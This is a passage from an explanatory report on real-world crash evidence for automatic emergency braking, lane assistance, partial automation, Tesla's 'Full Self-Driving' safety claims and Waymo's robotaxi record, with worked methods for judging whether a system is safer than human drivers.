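Using the mileage records, PARTS found that AEB reduced crashes per mile driven by 50%. The reduction was 48% when PARTS instead divided by control crashes, in which the car was rear-ended. The similar results are good evidence that being rear-ended is a fair measure of how much people drive. They are weaker evidence that drivers with and without AEB were otherwise alike, because neither calculation adjusted for the driver's age or sex.

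Control crashes also have to come from the same kind of driving as the crashes they are compared with, and this is a bigger problem for lane functions. A car driven mostly on empty country roads has many chances to run off the road but few to be rear-ended. In PARTS's data, 63% of the crashes in which a single vehicle left the road happened on two-lane roads, compared with 31% of the control crashes.

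The effect of AEB is also hard to measure in new cars, because almost all of them have it, which leaves few unequipped cars for comparison. For cars from 2020 onwards, PARTS estimated how unequipped cars would have done by extending the trend among unequipped cars from 2015 to 2019. If cars became safer faster than that trend for other reasons, the estimate would overstate AEB's benefit.

A crash counted as "prevented" may still have happened, because many minor crashes are never reported to the police. If automatic emergency braking (AEB) reduces a crash to a light bump and the drivers exchange phone numbers and leave, the crash won't appear in the data. This hardly matters for estimates of injuries, but it would matter for estimates of repair costs.

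### How much each function helps

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used the same vehicles and states to study crashes by severity. The raw figures in the table below come from applying the simple formula to the earlier study's published counts, and the other columns give PARTS's adjusted estimates from the injury study. PARTS calls lane departure prevention "lane keeping".

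| Function | Raw reduction | Adjusted reduction | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEB | 58% | 49% | 55% | 42% |
| Pedestrian AEB | 26% | 8.5% | 8% | 10% |
| Lane departure warning only | 8% | 2%, not significant | 5%, not significant | Not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | 32% | 5% | 9% | Not significant |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | 40% | 4% | 11% | 12% |

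AEB has by far the strongest evidence. The 49% estimate is precise to within about a percentage point, and the effect grew from 46% in cars from 2015–2017 to 52% in cars from 2021–2023. AEB can reduce injuries by more than it reduces crashes, because a car that brakes too late to avoid a collision still hits more slowly. The study cannot separate the crashes AEB prevented from those it only made milder.

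In about 87% of the "moderate or worse" crashes behind the 55% figure, police recorded nothing worse than a suspected minor injury. For fatal and serious injuries, the reduction was smaller, at 42%, with an interval of 36% to 47%. PARTS suggests that these crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which AEB was not designed to handle. It could not get a stable estimate for deaths alone. There is therefore strong evidence that AEB halves rear-end crashes, but not that it halves the deaths they cause.

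The estimated benefit for pedestrians is a disappointing 8.5%, with an interval of 3.6% to 13.2%. For fatal and serious injuries, the interval is wider, from 1.5% to 17.8%, so the benefit could be close to zero or much larger than estimated.

A study of newer cars found a much better result. The University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI, 2026) used the same general method on about 12 million General Motors vehicles from model years 2020 to 2024 and more than 700,000 police-reported crashes. It found that vehicles with pedestrian AEB had 35% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. The reduction in injury crashes was 57% for AEB, close to the PARTS figure, and 14% for lane keeping.

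It is unclear why the pedestrian results differ so much. GM's newer system may be better than the average of nine carmakers' systems going back to 2015. PARTS's own estimates were also higher for newer cars, but that difference could have been chance. The statistical adjustment probably matters too, since it removed about two-thirds of the raw effect in PARTS's data, and a somewhat different adjustment could produce a quite different estimate. GM supplied the equipment records and is UMTRI's long-standing partner, although UMTRI made the estimates independently. Pedestrian AEB in a new car probably does better than the 8.5% estimate, but the 35% estimate needs to be confirmed in other makes.

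The lane results depend even more on the adjustment. Cars with lane keeping and lane centring had 40% fewer road-departure crashes in the raw counts but only 4% fewer after adjustment, so most of the apparent benefit came from differences in the cars, drivers and roads. A modest error in the adjustment could double the remaining effect or erase it. Lane centring added almost nothing to lane keeping when PARTS counted all crashes. It reduced fatal and serious injuries by 12%, but the lower end of the interval was 0.9%.

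The small lane effects also suggest that drivers' carefulness doesn't explain most of AEB's 49% reduction. Careful people may be more likely to pay extra for safety functions, and police reports don't record how careful a driver is. But careful people should also run off the road less, and carmakers often sell AEB and lane functions together. If carefulness explained much of the 49%, cars with lane functions should also have had far fewer road departures. After adjustment, they had about 5% fewer.

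The way PARTS is run limits what the public can learn from it. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, the US Department of Transportation funds the work and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, does the analysis. NHTSA and each carmaker have one vote each, and they decide by consensus. MITRE gives carmakers pooled results to compare their own vehicles against. To keep carmakers anonymous, PARTS publishes results for a class of vehicle only if the class includes models from at least three of them. A buyer can therefore find out that AEB works well on average but not whether it works well in a particular car, which makes it hard to trust a good system more than a poor one.

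### Fitted, but perhaps not switched on

The carmakers' records show which functions each car had when it left the factory, but neither they nor the police reports show whether a function was on when the car crashed. PARTS suggests that lane functions may have done poorly partly because drivers had turned them off.

If a function is on in a share p of cars and prevents a share e of crashes when it is on, crash records show a reduction of about p × e. AEB was on in 93% of the cars in Mueller's dealership check, so if everyone left it on, the 49% reduction would rise only to about 53% (49% / 0.93). Lane departure warning without steering correction was on in 57% of cars, so PARTS's 2% reduction would rise to 3.5% (2% / 0.57), which is still tiny.

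This is rough, because the dealership cars were a different sample and people who switch a function off may crash more or less often than others. But switching the function off seems unlikely to explain the lane results by itself. A lane function can also be on but unable to act, for example when the road markings are worn or the car is moving too slowly.

Whether to count cars with the function switched off depends on what the comparison is for. A regulator deciding whether to require lane departure warning should count them, because a function that annoys people into switching it off will prevent few crashes. A driver who always leaves the warning on would rather know how well it works when it is on.

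### Partial automation

The difference between having a system fitted and using it matters much more for partial automation, which drivers have to switch on for each stretch of road. Most use it only occasionally, according to IIHS (2024). An effect on the few motorway miles driven with the system on could easily be too small to detect across all the miles driven.

The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which is affiliated with IIHS, compared insurance claims for 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues with different combinations of driver assistance functions. Claims for damage to other people's vehicles were 8% lower with forward collision warning and AEB. Neither adaptive cruise control nor ProPILOT Assist, which adds lane centring, brought a further reduction. For 2013–2017 BMW and Mini cars, these claims were 13% lower with warning and AEB and 25% lower when the car also had adaptive cruise control.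 BMW's partial automation, called Driving Assistant Plus, brought no statistically significant further reduction.

Insurance claims include many car-park dents, which could hide a benefit on fast roads. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, therefore calculated police-reported crashes per mile driven for the same models. She counted only rear-end and lane departure crashes, and looked separately at limited-access roads, such as motorways, where the systems are designed to work.

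The Nissan results looked excellent at first. Compared with Rogues that had no crash avoidance functions, those with warning and AEB had 49% fewer rear-end crashes, and those with ProPILOT Assist had 62% fewer. Cars with ProPILOT Assist therefore had about a quarter fewer of these crashes than cars with AEB (38 versus 51 for every 100 in the basic cars), which could be due to the lane centring and cruise control.

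Cicchino then checked roads where ProPILOT Assist could hardly have been responsible. On roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, drivers have little reason to use it, and below 37 mph its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. If the system were preventing the crashes, its advantage should have shrunk or disappeared there. The opposite happened for rear-end crashes:

| Crashes of Rogues with ProPILOT Assist | Compared with Rogues that had | Limited-access roads | Roads of 35 mph or less |
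|---|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | AEB alone | 26% fewer | 43% fewer |
| Lane departure | Lane departure prevention alone | 25% fewer | 31% fewer |

Something else about these cars or their owners must explain at least part of the difference. Headlights may be one factor. Rogues of those years had poor headlights unless the buyer chose a premium package, and cars with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have better ones. The advantage of cars with ProPILOT Assist in lane departure crashes grew to 43% on limited-access roads in the dark. Other IIHS research found that better-rated headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%.

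Headlights can hardly explain all of the difference, though. They would do little to prevent rear-end crashes in daylight, and the 43% difference on slow roads is far too large. Perhaps people who bought the expensive version drove more cautiously or in different places, but nobody has identified the cause. The smaller advantage on motorways doesn't mean that ProPILOT Assist makes motorway driving more dangerous, because the unidentified cause may have a larger effect on slow roads.

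The BMW data were less informative because the cars with partial automation also had a better system for preventing frontal crashes. Cicchino therefore could not isolate the effect of partial automation on rear-end crashes. She found no significant effect on lane departures. She concluded that there is "no convincing evidence" that partial automation prevents crashes, and IIHS's president, David Harkey, compared the technology to power windows and heated seats.

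This seems fair for the cars she studied, which were by then five to eleven years old. Newer systems steer better and some monitor the driver, so they may do better. PARTS's data on newer cars helps only a little in judging this, because many cars with lane centring also had adaptive cruise control, but PARTS did not separate those cars out.

Some evidence favours the components. Drivers using adaptive cruise control follow less closely and change lanes less, and IIHS regards both habits as potentially safer. In Cicchino's study, Rogues with adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer rear-end crashes than the basic cars, slightly better than the 49% for Rogues with AEB but no adaptive cruise control. But the premium-package problem also applies to this comparison.

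### Studies that record actual use

Researchers can avoid much of the guesswork if the car reports when its system is on. In *Large-Scale Telematics-Based L2 Super Cruise Field Evaluation*, LeBlanc, Kiefer and colleagues used data sent from customers' cars through GM's OnStar service to follow 2,636 Cadillac CT6 cars with Super Cruise, GM's hands-free partial automation, and 1,175 without it. Drivers with Super Cruise braked hard less often when it was engaged than when they drove manually in similar conditions.

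That is encouraging, but hard braking is only an indirect measure of danger. A driver who sees trouble ahead may take over before braking, so the event counts as manual driving. If the system fails to detect a stopped lorry, there will also be no hard braking until the driver notices it.

A follow-up study by LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues, *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, enlarged the fleet to 5,829 Cadillacs from model year 2021. Even this fleet is far too small to measure crashes. In PARTS's mileage data, cars with AEB ran into the vehicle ahead about once per 11 million miles. If each Cadillac covered 12,000 miles a year, the fleet would have about six such crashes a year, and Super Cruise would be on in only some of them.

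Convincing evidence on whether partial automation prevents crashes would need usage records from hundreds of thousands of cars, linked to crash reports. Carmakers already collect much of this data. PARTS calls mileage with the functions available and engaged a key refinement for future work. The safety benefit will remain unproven until someone publishes crash rates based on that mileage.

### Why track results shrink on the road

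A car that passes an automatic emergency braking (AEB) test stops or slows enough in nearly every run. On the road, AEB prevents about half of the crashes it is meant to prevent, and pedestrian AEB perhaps a tenth to a third. These results are not directly comparable, because tests record a pass or a speed reduction, while the road figures are shares of crashes. The gap is still large, and crash records suggest some of the reasons for it.

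PARTS compared crash reductions with results from NHTSA's official tests, including one in which a car at 45 mph approaches another at 20 mph, and found that models that failed had smaller crash reductions than average. But models with no recorded test result did better than average, for reasons PARTS could not establish, so the results are a crude way to rank cars. A buyer also cannot tell from a pass what share of crashes the system will prevent.

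Weather and light make a big difference. For each condition, PARTS published the share of cars with AEB among those that ran into the vehicle ahead and among those that were rear-ended. These shares are enough to repeat the two-by-two calculation:

| Condition | Raw reduction in crashes into the vehicle ahead |
|---|---|
| Dry road | 58% |
| Wet road | 54% |
| Snow or slush | 25% |
| Ice or frost | 22% |
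| Straight road | 58% |
| Curve | 43% |
| Daylight | 58% |
| Dark, with street lighting | 50% |
| Dark, without street lighting | 49% |

These figures are all probably too high, because they include none of the adjustments that lowered the overall figure from 58% to 49%. The differences between conditions are more informative than the levels. PARTS treats these differences as leads to investigate and warns that they do not establish how well AEB works in each condition. Still, the drop on snow and ice is to be expected, because a car with a quarter of the grip needs four times the distance to stop, and a system that brakes only when a crash is imminent has no distance to spare. PARTS also suggests that winter conditions may interfere with the sensors.

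The evidence on speed is mixed. AEB should work least well in fast crashes, because cars need much more room to stop, and its smaller effect on fatal and serious injuries fits that. But PARTS found that AEB was less effective where the speed limit was lower. That comparison cannot isolate the effect of speed, because a speed limit is a poor guide to how fast a car was going, and slow streets have more junctions, where AEB also did worse.

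Real crashes also include situations that the standard tests leave out or cover only in part. AEB prevented fewer crashes when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, a bus or a lorry than when it was a car. A vehicle that cuts in leaves less time to react than one that has been in view for several seconds. Teenagers may pose a similar problem for pedestrian AEB. Among the cars that injured someone aged 15 to 19 on foot or on a bicycle, 29% had pedestrian AEB, compared with 24% of the cars that injured someone aged 20 to 64. PARTS could not explain the difference, but suggested, among other possibilities, that teenagers behave more riskily and come into the sensors' view later.

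The benefit of AEB also depends on the driver's age, even though the system brakes by itself. AEB cut crashes by 52% for drivers under 25, but by 35% for those 75 and over. PARTS speculates that older drivers more often get into situations that AEB handles badly, such as another vehicle moving into their lane. Advising an elderly parent to buy a car with AEB is still good advice, but the usual claim that it halves rear-end crashes overstates the benefit for drivers that age.

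Heavier vehicles also benefited less from AEB. Excluding the heaviest pickups, PARTS found that AEB's effect fell by about 4% for every extra 1,000 pounds of rated weight. It could not separate the effect of weight from other differences in big vehicles and how they are used.

Finally, most crashes are not of the kind that a given function can prevent. Only about 583,000 (8%) of the 7.7 million crash-involved vehicles in PARTS's data had run into the back of another vehicle in the type of crash it studied for AEB, so halving these crashes would remove only a few per cent of the total. Insurance claims show the same pattern. With warning and AEB, the Nissan Rogue's police-reported rear-end crashes fell by 49%, while claims for damage to other people's vehicles fell by 8%. Both figures describe the same functions in the same model, so an advertiser could choose to quote only the larger one.

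## How to check a claim that a system is safer than a human

Companies often summarize a safety record as a ratio, such as "seven times safer than a human driver". This ratio is the human crash rate divided by the system's, with both measured in crashes per mile. It is informative only if both rates cover the same kind of crash in the same kind of driving, and if the system's cars have driven enough miles that luck is an unlikely explanation.

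### What a fair comparison has to match

| What to match | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Crash severity | Most crashes are minor, so a system looks far safer if only its serious crashes count but humans' minor ones count too |
| Reporting rules | Sensors can record every scrape, while people leave many crashes unreported |
| Road type | Cars crash less often per mile on motorways than on city streets |
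| Place | Traffic, weather and police practice vary between cities |
| Vehicle age | Newer cars have better crash avoidance functions, whoever is driving |
| Who was driving | Human averages include drunk drivers, and a supervised system has a human to correct it |

An invented example shows how a large advantage can shrink. Suppose a system has 0.2 airbag crashes per million miles, and its maker compares this with a benchmark of 2 crashes per million miles. The system looks ten times safer. But the benchmark counts all crashes, and only a fifth of them set off an airbag, so the comparable rate is 0.4. If people driving cars as new as the system's have a quarter fewer airbag crashes than the average driver, their rate is 0.3. The system then has a third fewer airbag crashes per mile than those drivers.

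| Human benchmark | Crashes per million miles | The system's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes, all cars | 2.0 | 10 times |
| Airbag crashes, all cars | 0.4 | 2 times |
| Airbag crashes, newer cars | 0.3 | 1.5 times |

The system's own record is the same in every row. A 1.5-fold advantage would still mean a third fewer serious crashes, which is worth having, but a buyer who heard "ten times safer" would expect 90% fewer. Also comparing the system with humans on similar roads could shrink the advantage further, or increase it if the system drives mostly on difficult streets.

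### What US companies have to report

A mismatch can also make a system look worse than it is. In *Rise of the machines*, the IIHS study of Waymo's robotaxis, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) had to deal with two very different sets of reporting rules.

Police reports are the main record of human drivers' crashes. California and Texas require one when the damage reaches $1,000, and Arizona's threshold was $300. But drivers failed to report more than half of US crashes in 2019, including about a third of the crashes that injured someone.

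The main crash record for automated cars is a set of reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order, which covers Level 2 systems and above. Makers of partially automated cars must report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of the impact and the crash hurt or killed someone or left a vehicle needing a tow. Operators of driverless cars originally had to report any physical contact, and one report concerned a car that scraped its underside while turning into a car park. In June 2025 NHTSA introduced damage thresholds closer to those for police reports.

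The difference between the two sets of rules can reverse the result. Between July 2021 and December 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's cars seem to have crashed almost twice as often. After Teoh and colleagues excluded the crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, Waymo's rate was 1.3 per million miles.

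The order does not require companies to report mileage, so nobody outside the carmaker can calculate a crash rate for a Level 2 system from the federal reports. Among driverless operators, Waymo publishes its mileage, but others publish little or none. NHTSA describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Deaths matter most to the public, but they are rare. The US rate is about 1.1 per 100 million miles, so a fleet can drive a long way without a death and still be more dangerous than average.

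Suppose a system has driven n miles without a death. If its true death rate is r per mile, the probability of such a clean record is

P(no deaths) = e^(−rn)

This probability falls to 5% when rn equals the natural logarithm of 20, which is almost exactly 3. A system with a death rate above 3/n would therefore have had at least a 95% chance of causing a death by now. This makes 3/n the 95% upper bound on the rate. To show that a system is no worse than the US average, the bound has to be at most 1.1 per 100 million miles:

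n = 3 ÷ (1.1 / 100 million) ≈ 273 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, published this calculation in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a slightly lower death rate and got 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

That is the most favourable case. A single death raises the upper bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the distance required to about 430 million miles. Showing that a system is better than average also takes much more driving than showing that it is no worse. Average driving leads to about 11 deaths in a billion miles, and driving that is 20% safer leads to about 9. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, which is why Kalra and Paddock concluded that showing such an improvement would take billions of miles.

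Checking a claim about more common crashes takes far less driving. Human drivers in the cities that Teoh and colleagues studied had about 1.5 injury crashes per million miles, so by the same formula two million miles without an injury crash would be enough. Most safety claims are therefore about crashes, not deaths. The reduction in deaths may differ from the reduction in crashes. This may be true of AEB, which prevents a smaller share of fatal and serious injuries than of rear-end crashes overall.

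### Tesla's "seven times safer"

The most disputed safety figures are Tesla's, for its supervised "Full Self-Driving" (FSD). Tesla records a "major collision" when a crash sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. It attributes the crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact. TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter* lists the figures behind the claim:

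| | Miles per major collision |
|---|---|
| Teslas using FSD | 5.1 million |
| Teslas driven manually, with functions such as AEB | 2.3 million |
| Tesla's "U.S. average" | 699,000 |

Tesla's February 2026 update showed a slightly better rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles (830 in about 4.4 billion miles), according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*.

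The "seven times safer" claim comes from dividing 5.1 million by 699,000, which gives 7.3. But people driving Teslas manually already do 3.3 times better than the "U.S. average" in the table. FSD multiplies that by only 2.2, so the larger part of the claimed advantage does not come from FSD.

A claim that a system is safer than a human depends heavily on the benchmark. Tesla says it divided all the miles driven in the US by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of tow-away crashes, in which at least one passenger vehicle needed a tow. It chose this sample because the alternatives were further from its own definition of a crash. One covers police-reported crashes in general, about 72% of which damaged only property, and the other covers only fatal crashes. This is a sensible reason to choose the sample, but many tow-away crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. The count also seems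 to include vehicles that were driven away from a crash in which only the other vehicle needed a tow.

In May 2026 a Reuters investigation, which Carrier Management (2026) republished, found that Tesla could have compared only airbag crashes on both sides, because the federal data show which crashes involved airbags. At Reuters' request, Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at UMTRI, recalculated an earlier Tesla claim of "10 times safer" in this way, and the advantage fell to about three times. Two other researchers checked his work.

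The tenfold figure also included Tesla's older system, Autopilot, which is meant for highways, where crashes are less frequent. Tesla removed Autopilot from its figures in November 2025, which lowered the claim to sevenfold, but it kept the tow-away benchmark. If the same correction applies, the sevenfold figure falls to a little over twofold.

Benedetti cautioned that even the corrected figure did not show FSD to be three times safer, because other mismatches remained. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average US vehicle 12.8. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, suggests how much this could matter. In 2025, drivers of early Teslas that lack functions such as AEB had about 1.2 major collisions per million miles, compared with 0.5 in manually driven Teslas that have these functions. Neither group was using FSD. The owners and their driving may differ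 too, and the older cars had only 189 of these crashes, but a gap of more than twofold is a good reason to compare cars of similar age.

Some of the mismatches work against Tesla. Its cars report crashes automatically, while the federal sample leaves out crashes not reported to the police. Tesla also counts crashes that set off only a single-use restraint other than an airbag. A benchmark restricted to police-reported airbag crashes may therefore make human drivers look somewhat better than they are. People probably report most crashes serious enough to set off an airbag, so correcting for these mismatches seems unlikely to restore a sevenfold advantage.

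Tesla's other headline figures have a weaker basis. The company had no comparable federal count of minor collisions, so it estimated a "U.S. average" by multiplying its average for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among its own manually driven cars. It split the average between highways and other roads in a similar way. Its claim of seven times fewer minor collisions is therefore not based on an actual count of minor collisions among other cars, and it is also affected by the tow-away mismatch. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the report "marketing puffery, and not a serious safety analysis". Ten of the eleven researchers who reviewed Tesla's methods for Reuters took a similar view.

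### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla says in its defence that the US average is only a supporting figure. It says the most direct and valid comparison is between Teslas using FSD and manually driven Teslas, because the same sensors record both. According to Tesla, this comparison makes the benefit "clear and undeniable".

This answers the complaint about severity, and much of the complaint about reporting. The evidence for European regulators also gives rates by road type. These are for North America from January to October 2025:

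| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Manual: major collisions per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorways | 63% | 46% | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% |
| Main through roads | 11% | 10% | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% |
| Busier town roads | 22% | 33% | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% |
| Residential and service roads | 4% | 11% | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% |

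With all roads combined, FSD had 61% fewer major collisions per million miles than manual drivers. But drivers used FSD disproportionately on motorways, where crashes are less frequent with or without it. If manual drivers had split their miles between road types as FSD users did, they would have had about 0.39 major collisions per million miles instead of 0.51, and FSD's rate would have been 49% lower.

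Halving serious crashes would be a major achievement, and the difference is too large to be random variation. But the comparison leaves out much of what makes a mile dangerous. Tesla tells the European regulators that it cannot control for traffic, weather, light or how complicated the driving was. It calls the results "observational associations", which is much more cautious than "clear and undeniable".

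The main problem is that drivers choose when to use the system. If a driver switches FSD off in a snowstorm, the most dangerous miles of the trip count as manual driving. Reuters notes that people often avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic, where it feels unsafe. The cars being compared may also still differ in age, because Tesla counted FSD miles only in cars with Hardware 4, the version of its computer it wants to launch in Europe. Tesla describes no such restriction for manual driving.

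Critics object to Tesla's five-second rule because NHTSA's reporting order uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers into a bad position and the driver takes over and crashes ten seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual. A 30-second window would include that crash, but also others that had nothing to do with FSD. NHTSA chose the longer window to find possible defects, for which too many reports are better than too few. Tesla could publish the crash rate with both windows to show whether the choice makes a difference.

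Tesla probably already has the data for a much better test. It could compare the crash rate of cars with FSD, counting all miles whether the system was on or off, with that of Teslas of the same age without it. Drivers switching FSD off in the snow would then no longer improve its record. Tesla could also check whether FSD customers crash less than other owners when both are driving manually. If they do, part of the apparent benefit comes from the customers. Cicchino similarly found that Nissans with ProPILOT Assist had fewer crashes even on roads where the system could hardly have helped.

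### A supervised system's record includes the driver

Even a perfectly matched comparison would measure FSD and its supervising driver together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software makes a mistake that would cause a serious crash every 10,000 miles, and that drivers correct 499 of every 500 such mistakes. The cars then crash once per 5 million miles, about as often as Tesla reports. If drivers become a little less careful and correct only 495 of every 500, cars with the same software crash once per million miles, five times as often.

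Tesla makes a point similar to that of the European regulators when it lists the driver's ability to take over among the causes of its low collision rates. Several former Tesla employees who labelled video to train the software told Reuters about clips of drivers taking over, some at the last second because FSD had not recognised pedestrians on a crossing. Reuters did not see the clips, and they do not show how often this happens. But crash rates don't count these near misses, so they cannot show how much the system's safety depends on the driver.

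The joint record is still useful to a customer who intends to supervise. If the comparison were fair, it would show that this customer is safer with FSD than without it, but not that the customer can safely stop supervising. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, came close to drawing that second conclusion in November 2025, when he told shareholders that Tesla was almost comfortable letting people text and drive, and would look closely at the safety statistics before allowing it. Those statistics come from drivers Tesla requires to watch the road. Six months later, Tesla had not allowed texting.

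### The figures before regulators

Tesla's FSD does not meet UN Regulation 171, partly because it starts manoeuvres by itself without always prompting the driver to hold the wheel. Tesla therefore sought approval under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law, which allows exemptions for new technology that is at least as safe. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system for the Netherlands in April 2026 and is seeking approval across the EU.

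It is unclear how much the American crash statistics influenced this decision. The News International's *Tesla's FSD '32,000 lives saved' claim challenged by experts* (2026) reports that RDW said it had tested FSD itself and had not relied on marketing claims, but would not confirm whether it had checked the US figures. Tesla says RDW took part in a months-long audit of whether the company had counted each collision once and correctly attributed it to FSD or manual driving. An audit like this can show that the counts are accurate, but it can't show that the groups are comparable.

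Tesla also reported that its engineers had driven 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision caused by FSD's performance. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a true rate as high as 3.8 collisions per million miles. Manually driven Teslas in North America have about 0.5 major collisions per million miles, and at that rate ordinary drivers would have about a two-in-three chance of covering the same distance without one. The European test drives may have revealed a lot about how FSD handles roundabouts, but they provide almost no evidence about its rate of serious crashes.

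After the Dutch approval, a Tesla policy manager told Swedish officials in slides that FSD could have prevented 32,000 deaths and 1.9 million injuries. A little under 40,000 people die on US roads each year, so this would be more than four in every five deaths. The estimate assumes that an FSD-equipped Tesla replaces every vehicle in the country, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each is at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaces. The Swedish Transport Agency said it would "look behind headline figures", according to Carscoops' *Tesla Says FSD Is 10 Times Safer Than Humans, Senators Want Proof*.

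US Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA on 16 June 2026 (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). Their letter repeats the objections about severity, vehicle age and the five-second window, and adds that a crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it to Tesla. This could hide some of the worst crashes, though it should affect manually driven Teslas too. The senators asked whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's claims or requested the data behind them. They also wanted carmakers to be required to disclose mileage, road types and the methods behind any public safety claim.

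The senators asked for answers by 6 July. NHTSA said it had received the letter and was reviewing it, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). No fuller reply appears to be public. When Reuters asked about Tesla's claims a month earlier, NHTSA referred the news agency to the Federal Trade Commission, which polices advertising. The commission declined to comment on the statistics and had taken no enforcement action against Tesla.

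Outsiders can learn little from the individual crash reports either. Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of all Level 2 reports. That does not show that Teslas are more dangerous, since Lambert believes their drivers also cover the most miles with driver assistance. But Tesla blacks out the crash description in 99.9% of its reports as confidential business information. It also removes the software version, so outsiders cannot tell whether an update made the system safer or more dangerous. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota black out almost none of their descriptions.

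Lambert has been working around the redactions in crash reports by matching the time, town and vehicle to local news stories about fatal crashes. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported further matches. These cases show that the system was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, but not that it caused the crash. The redacted descriptions might help to establish whether it did.

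### Waymo's record against human drivers

The evidence for Waymo's robotaxis is much better. It comes from crashes on public roads, so it is separate from the company's simulated comparisons with reference driver models.

Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 reports that operators of Level 4 vehicles had filed under NHTSA's order. They removed duplicates and reports of incidents that happened in private car parks, happened during manual driving or were not really crashes, which left 736. They then read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police if the car had not had expensive sensors and a well-known name on it, counting every "maybe" as a yes. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion.

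Of Waymo's 372 driverless crashes, 64 passed this test. The comparison with human drivers covers the same urban areas and years and excludes motorways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not yet use:

| | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Injury crashes | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
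| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The 95% confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60% to 75%. The results for individual cities are less certain, and the two crashes in Austin are too few to support much of a conclusion. Waymo drove disproportionately in Phoenix, where the human crash rate was highest, but this hardly affects the overall reduction. Weighting the human rates by where Waymo drove gives a reduction of 67%.

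Judging crashes from short, partly redacted descriptions is subjective, but only very large errors would change the conclusion. At the human rate, Waymo's cars would have had about 200 police-reportable crashes. They would have reached that number only if the researchers had wrongly excluded nearly 140 of the 308 crashes they set aside. The researchers also don't seem to have been too lenient, since the reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable but only 16% of those they excluded.

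Checking whether Waymo's cars and the human drivers drove in comparable conditions is hard. Almost half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes, and nobody has published the mileage by speed limit needed to adjust for this. The human figures for San Francisco also include Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo drove mainly in the city. If dense city streets produce more crashes per mile, the San Francisco comparison may understate Waymo's safety relative to human drivers.

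The human benchmark includes old cars and drunk drivers, so the study does not show that Waymo is safer than a sober person in a new car. One result suggests that newer technology does not fully explain Waymo's lower crash rate. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, a larger reduction than the 49% that PARTS found for automatic emergency braking (AEB). The lower end of the interval is still a 63% reduction, although Waymo had only two such crashes.

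The 81% reduction in injury crashes is partly due to empty cars. In 31 of the 64 crashes, Waymo's car had nobody in it, so fewer people were at risk. If those 31 crashes had matched the mix of outcomes in the crashes with passengers on board, the reduction would have been roughly 74%. Empty cars are a benefit if they replace cars with people in them, but not if they add traffic.

The study provides almost no evidence about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million miles, but human drivers in the same places were involved in only 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet with the human rate would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none over the same distance. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles by June 2026. At the human rate, that distance would have led to about six fatal crashes, so a new comparison would be more informative.

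Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that NAMIC, a trade association of US insurers, has asked for credible claims data on how often automated cars crash, how badly, who or what caused the crash and what repairs cost. This request is reasonable even if the IIHS result is right, because a car that crashes a third as often could still be expensive to insure if a light bump destroys a costly sensor. Claims also include some crashes that never reach the police, and insurers have to decide who was at fault. Waymo has published a study of its own liability claims, but insurers would need comparable data from other companies too.

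### Why Waymo's result does not apply to supervised systems

A Level 2 car's safety depends partly on the driver supervising it, so Waymo's low crash rate does not show how safe a Level 2 car is. A Waymo car drives itself with nobody inside ready to take over, although the company's staff can advise it remotely.

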